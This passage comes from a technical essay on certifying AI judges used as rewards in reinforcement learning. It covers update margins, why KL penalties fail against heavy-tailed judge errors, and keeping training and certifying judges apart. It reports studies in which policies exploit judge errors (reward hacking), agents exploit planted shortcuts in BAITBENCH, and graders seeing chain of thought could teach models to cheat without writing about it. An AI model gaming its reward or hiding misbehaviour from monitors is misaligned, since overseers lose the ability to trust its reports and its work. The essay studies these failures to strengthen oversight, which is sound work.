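Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock investment and a set of safety questions. In each case, its risk was lower than that of the alternatives and stayed below the limit about as often as intended. On the safety questions, a language model could refuse to answer, and the risk was the error rate among the questions it answered. But the policies were a fixed series of fine-tuned checkpoints, so the collected data did not influence later policies.

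### A margin for every update

A simpler approach is to widen the safety margin before each update. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this for vehicles that share space with others. A self-driving car stays outside a certain radius around a pedestrian's predicted path, but the pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new driving policy can make the old radius too small. After each batch of drives, they compute the radius q that contains the observed paths at the desired rate. The next radius is

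r_next = q + s · (size of the policy change),

where s limits how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond to a change in policy.

The size of the policy change depends in turn on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore assume that the margin is at most κ times the change in radius. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the solution is

r_next = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In the drone test, the radius r started at 8 metres, q was about 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres.

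In the car simulation, the predicted region contained the pedestrian's path at the 90% target rate with the margin. Without the margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds, even with recalibration after each update. Leaving the margin out did no visible harm in the drone test, where the other drones had already learned to avoid collisions and hardly reacted to the policy change.

For a judge, the developer could measure the policy change by total variation distance. If the judge accepts 40% of cases and each update moves the policy by at most 0.01, one update can add up to 2.5 percentage points to the disagreement rate among accepted cases. Without new labels, these increases add up, so four updates could raise a guaranteed limit of 10% to 20%. If people label new outputs after every update, the developer only has to allow for the increase from the next one.

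Even with new labels, the chances of an unlucky calibration set add up, as with any series of certificates, and errors in the estimated radius carry over from round to round. If each error is at most C and κ is below 1/3, the radius ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of its stable value. This bound is 2.5C for κ = 0.2 and 10C for κ = 0.3. The drone test used κ = 0.6, so the convergence theorem didn't apply, although the radius still settled at about 1 metre.

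### Why a KL penalty is weaker

The KL penalty in ordinary training, with weight b, also restrains the policy. But it limits only an average of log likelihood ratios, which can be small even if one ratio is enormous. If a trick used to appear in one in a million answers and now appears in one in a hundred, and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, although the trick is 10,000 times as common.

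*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the known formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The formula multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/b) and rescales. With b = 0.05, if one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a penalty based on χ² divergence, which averages the likelihood ratio instead of its logarithm. The χ² divergence for the trick above is about 100, so this penalty would be far stronger.

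Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. They write the score as true quality plus an error. Consider a policy that moves a small share c/t of its answers to ones that score above t. The average score rises by at least about c, and the KL divergence is roughly

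(c/t) · ln((c/t) / P(score > t)).

Suppose the chance of a score above t is t⁻³. Moving 1% of answers above 1,000 raises the average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Moving one answer in 10,000 above a million raises it by at least 100 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. The average score can therefore grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. True quality barely changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before. If the chance were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising the average by 10 points by moving answers above any large t would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

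The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing. They also prove that true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit.

This result requires the judge's errors to be independent of answer quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge makes errors only on mediocre answers, with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others correctly. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, so average quality stops growing under extreme selection. They say it falls back to 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, so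 they suspect that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues saw.

Scores between 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails, so a trick used in 1% of answers can raise a judge's average score by at most 0.01. Using the judge's log-odds as the reward removes this limit. Even with bounded scores, a small KL divergence can break an agreement guarantee, as we saw with the distance bounds.

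A KL penalty also uses no information about which approved answers are right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that such a penalty therefore can't guarantee fewer false approvals without also reducing correct answers. If the right and wrong approved answers were swapped, the judge's verdicts and the policy's updates would be the same, so an update that helps in one case does harm in the other. Correctness labels on some of the approved answers can distinguish the two cases. In the paper's experiments, a correction based on such labels reduced false approvals and increased correct answers.

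### The missing test with an AI judge

None of these papers tests its method on a risk defined as people's disagreement with an AI judge. In the closest experiment, Prinster and colleagues and Guo and colleagues each filtered medical claims written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. In Guo and colleagues' version, the filter kept a claim if GPT-4o's confidence in it was above a threshold, and the risk was the share of kept claims that were false. This is much like a judge that abstains, but the labels came from comparisons with reference answers. Prinster and colleagues' threshold method kept the average risk within the limit. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 random splits, that method didn't reliably keep the risk within the limit on individual splits, but their own method did.

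GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers stayed the same throughout, so this experiment tested only the choice of threshold, not a restriction on the policy. To test the restriction, a developer would have to train a policy against a judge, cap its likelihood ratios, and have people label what it then writes. The developer would also need accurate probabilities from the two policies, which Landesberg and Narayan couldn't get even for two copies of the same model.

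## Keeping the training judge apart from the certifying judge

The judge whose score serves as the reward (the training judge) should not also certify the finished policy. Training favors answers that this judge scores highly, including those it overrates, so its score overstates the policy's quality. A separate certifying judge, kept out of training, also makes errors, but the policy was not rewarded for exploiting them. Training therefore inflates the certifying judge's score only to the extent that the two judges make the same mistakes.

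### How much of the error carries over

In the earlier best-of-16 example, quality and the judge's error had the same spread, and both averaged 1.25 for the winner. Suppose a certifying judge's errors have that same spread and a correlation of ρ with the training judge's errors. If the errors are normally distributed and only the training judge's score decided the winner, the certifying judge overrates the winner by ρ × 1.25 on average.

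The same reasoning works for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose each judge wrongly approves a share p of bad answers, and these mistakes have a correlation of ρ. A bad answer then fools both judges with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the share of the training judge's false approvals that the certifying judge repeats:

p + ρ(1 − p).

Let p be 5%. After training, the training judge approves every answer the policy writes, although 30% of them are bad. The certifying judge approves all the good answers and the share of bad ones given by the formula.

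| Correlation of errors | Certifying judge overrates the best-of-16 winner by | False approvals it repeats | People's disagreement with its approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 52.5% | 18.4% |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 90.5% | 27.9% |
| 1 (the same judge) | 1.25 | 100% | 30% |

In this example, disagreement stays at or below 10% only if the correlation is no higher than about 0.22. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured an average correlation of 0.39 between language models, which would give about 15% disagreement.

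The difference between the two judges' scores is a poor guide to how much they overrate the winner. In the best-of-16 example, this difference is (1 − ρ) × 1.25. At a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the judges differ by 0.12, while both overrate the winner by more than one point.

The formula also assumes that the mistakes training exploits are typical of the training judge's mistakes, which may not be true. If both judges accept an empty opener that the old policy wrote once in 10,000 answers, this shared flaw hardly affects the correlation measured on the old answers. But once training has led the policy to write little else, both judges will make the same mistake on almost every answer.

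### Grading the same answers twice

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the grades of two judges throughout training. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, and GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by deciding which rubric criteria each answer met. Every 20 steps, each model answered a separate set of test questions, and both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded those answers against the same rubrics. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for every answer in training.

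In the medical run with the largest model, Claude's score rose to a peak of 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues also tracked overclaiming, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and Claude rejects. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted 87.7% of the criteria, and Claude rejected almost half of those, or 41.5% of all criteria. The opposite disagreement, where only Claude accepts a criterion, affected just 2.5%. Overclaiming is worth recording separately because the gap is the difference between these two rates and would be zero if the judges disagreed equally often in both directions.

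They then tested a remedy that drops a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step, so that no criterion counts every time. These are the averages for the largest model over steps 400 to 600, with about half of the criteria dropped.

| Measure | Medical, full rubric | Medical, dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on training questions | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% |
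| Claude's score on test questions | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Gap between the judges (points) | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaimed criteria | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

The two science policies receive nearly the same training reward, although Claude's scores for them differ by 7 points. Dropout reduces the problem but does not solve it, because Claude still rejects a large share of what the training judge credits.

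Because Claude is not a human grader, Yang and colleagues don't treat the size of the gap as meaningful. A judge that always scores 20 points too low would create a gap even without reward hacking. They rely instead on the change over time, since a constant bias can't make one score fall while the other rises. But if Claude scores templated answers lower than people would, its score will fall as the policy produces more of them. Yang and colleagues found that answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and that every late science answer under the full rubric hit the length limit. These findings make a real decline likely, but measuring it would require human labels.

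### Choosing the second judge

A certifying judge can also apply a different test from the training judge. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Part of its reward came from a judge that scored each rewrite against a rubric based on expert feedback. In the final test, a separate model with fixed parameters answered each question from the documents the rewritten query had found. Two other judges, from different model families, compared these answers with reference answers, without access to the rubric. A rewrite that scored well with the training judge would therefore help in this test only if it also led to better answers.

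The gains remained, but they were small. When the system used three documents, the two judges' average score rose from 0.743 with a reward based only on retrieval to about 0.755 with the rubric added. All three rubric weightings beat the retrieval-only reward, with three documents and with ten. The share of questions with the right document in the top three, which can be measured without a judge, also rose from 71.9% to as much as 74.0%.

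Bansal and colleagues take the two judges' steady disagreement of about 12% as a sign that they score independently, but disagreement as they define it doesn't support this. They use the standard deviation of the two scores for each question, which is half the difference between them, so the judges' scores differ by about 0.24 on average. One judge's average score is 0.21 higher than the other's, so most of the disagreement could come from that judge consistently scoring higher. Two judges can differ in this way and still make the same mistakes.

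Using another model family is the usual way to reduce overlap. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour their own family. They gave AI agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 1,258 runs had exploited it. The agents included models from both judges' families.

The two judges differ in strictness, so comparing their reports directly would be misleading. On agents from neither family, GPT-5.4 reported cheating 4.7 percentage points more often than Claude did. The difference shrank to 2.2 points on GPT's own runs, which suggests that GPT-5.4 is about 2.5 points more lenient towards its own family. It grew to 5.6 points on Claude's runs, which suggests that Claude is about 0.8 points more lenient towards its own. Both 95% intervals include zero, but only narrowly for GPT-5.4.

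None of the agents in the test came from the same model family as the third judge, GLM-5.2. It reported cheating in 59.5% of runs, close to the other two judges' average of 57.1%. This is some evidence against favouritism, but the test can't detect a bias that all the judges share. No one had trained the agents against these judges either, so the test doesn't show how much training would exploit the overlap between judges.

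Model family is only a rough guide to how much two judges' weaknesses overlap. For example, Lyu and colleagues compared two Qwen judges and found that they had very different weaknesses.

### How the separation leaks

Two judges from different companies may have learned from much of the same web text and the same public preference data. If we again split each judge's error into a common and a particular part, and the two judges have equal error variance, the correlation between their errors is the common part's share of that variance. Mistakes in a set of human labels used to train both judges belong to the common part. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is worse, because a certifying judge trained on the training judge's verdicts learns its errors too. The correlation could then be close to 1 even though the certifying judge took no part in training the policy.

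The certifying judge can also influence the policy if its scores are used to choose the checkpoint. Yang and colleagues' test schedule gives 30 checkpoints over 600 steps. Suppose all 30 are equally good, and the certifying judge's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will then be about 2 points too high on average. Yang and colleagues avoid this bias in their main comparison by averaging over a fixed range of steps. Choosing one of 30 checkpoints exerts far less optimization pressure than training does, but the developer can avoid even that by using a third judge to choose the checkpoint.

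In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used the same judge, GPT-OSS-20B, to supply the reward, select which checkpoint to report based on held-out questions, and grade the final test. By this judge's grading, the policy improved from 26.1% to 71.7%. The test questions were new, which guards against memorized answers but not against answers that exploit the judge. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that their result can't rule out such exploitation.

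They did find gains on benchmarks with fixed answers, which need no judge. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond and from 84.5% to 85.4% on school mathematics. This suggests the policy probably improved, but the GPQA score started at about the level of guessing among four options, and some of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format. We can't determine from these benchmarks how much of the 45.6-point rise in the judge's score was real.

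Choosing which run to report is another form of selection. Yang and colleagues ran one medical configuration twice with the 4-billion-parameter model, and Claude's average score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. Their main comparison uses the first run, which beat the full rubric's 23.2% by 3 points. The second run would have shown no gain. A later comparison, with a variant that drops similar criteria together, uses the second run as its baseline, and the variant comes out 2.8 points ahead. With the earlier run of each method, the variant would have been 1.1 points behind. Readers can check this because Yang and colleagues disclose all four runs, but they could not if a developer published only the favourable run.

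The same principle applies to evidence other than a judge's score. Developers use monitors to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, for signs of cheating. If the graders that determine the reward can read it too, training may teach the model to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI therefore aims to keep the chain of thought hidden from graders during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* recounts that graders accidentally had access to it in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found little evidence of harm from these incidents. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also tests during training how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour, which could reveal that graders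 had gained access without anyone noticing.

### Asking the same holdout many times

Even a judge with no errors can give a misleading result if the developer keeps testing on the same cases. In one of Prasad and colleagues' tasks, for example, the labels are coin flips, so no method can do better than 50% on new data. An agent can score unlimited solutions on a public test set, which has 20 cases in the smallest version. If it submits 100 sets of random guesses to that version, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets 15 or more right. In runs that the judges classified as cheating on this task, accuracy was typically 25 points higher on the public test than on hidden data.

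Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout*. The developer works freely with one set of labels and can consult a second set, the holdout, only through an algorithm. For each question, the algorithm compares the answers from the two sets. If they are close, it returns the first set's answer, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout's answer with random noise added and counts that answer against a fixed limit.

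Suppose a developer is tuning a judge's prompt and the algorithm tolerates a difference of about 4 points. If agreement with people is 94% on the working labels and 93% on the holdout, the algorithm returns 94%. If agreement on the holdout is only 86%, it returns a number near 86% and uses up some of its budget. It also adds noise to the tolerance. The developer can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Once the budget runs out, the developer needs a new holdout.

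The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015) designed for machine learning competitions, limits what a leaderboard reveals. It shows a new score, rounded, only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Competitors base each entry on the scores they have seen, so fewer possible sequences of scores mean fewer possible entries, and less chance that one of them fits the test set by luck.

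We can bound the measurement error by counting these histories. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a judge on 500 labelled cases and wants 90% confidence that every measured disagreement rate is close to the true one. If the developer had listed all 100 versions in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) would put every measurement within 9 percentage points of the truth. If the developer instead adapts each version to feedback from a Ladder with 5-point steps, the same kind of bound gives 24 points. With exact scores after every attempt, it gives 79 points, which is too loose to be useful. Bringing the Ladder's bound down to 5 points would take about 11,000 labels. These are worst-case limits, and ordinary tuning may do much less damage, but the Ladder suits large competitions better than a calibration set of 500.

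A stricter rule needs fewer labels. If the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, the only possible history before each attempt is that all earlier attempts failed. Dividing δ by the planned number of attempts is then enough, even if the developer changes the judge after every failure.

This correction is necessary even with new labels for each attempt, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If a developer tests ten policies and reports only the one that passes, readers can't tell its certificate from any other.

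The reusable holdout and the Ladder protect against overfitting to a particular set of cases. If a certifying judge supplies the labels, these methods estimate that judge's verdicts more accurately but do not correct its systematic errors.

### Human labels on the trained policy's outputs

Even a certifying judge that has never influenced the policy needs new human labels before it can guarantee anything about the trained policy. It was calibrated on older outputs, and the trained policy's outputs may follow a different distribution. Some answers may be new to both judges, and the certifying judge may be confidently wrong about them even though the policy was never trained against it.

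As with any trained policy, the developer has to freeze the policy and the judge and recalibrate on newly labelled outputs. The labellers should not see either judge's verdict. Agreement between the two judges can't replace these labels. In Prasad and colleagues' study, the two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but in 23 mostly difficult cases where they agreed and a person had given a clear label, their verdict matched that label only 18 times.

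Keeping the two judges separate makes the certificate easier to obtain. In the table of correlations, people disagree with 2.1% of the certifying judge's approvals if its errors are independent of the training judge's. With 60 labelled approvals and a threshold fixed in advance, the certifying judge would pass at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10 about 87% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, the true disagreement rate is 18.4%. This exceeds α, so the judge should fail, and more labels would only make that clearer.

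The same labels also directly measure how much the two judges' errors overlap. If people reject 60 answers that the training judge approved, and the certifying judge approved 12 of those, the certifying judge repeats 20% of the training judge's false approvals on this policy. This figure is more useful than a correlation measured on old answers because it includes the mistakes that the policy learned to exploit during training.

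A developer who has a list of the certifying judge's mistakes can correct them and use the improved judge as the next reward. This may well produce a better policy, but it turns the certifying judge into a training judge, so the next policy needs a different judge to certify it.
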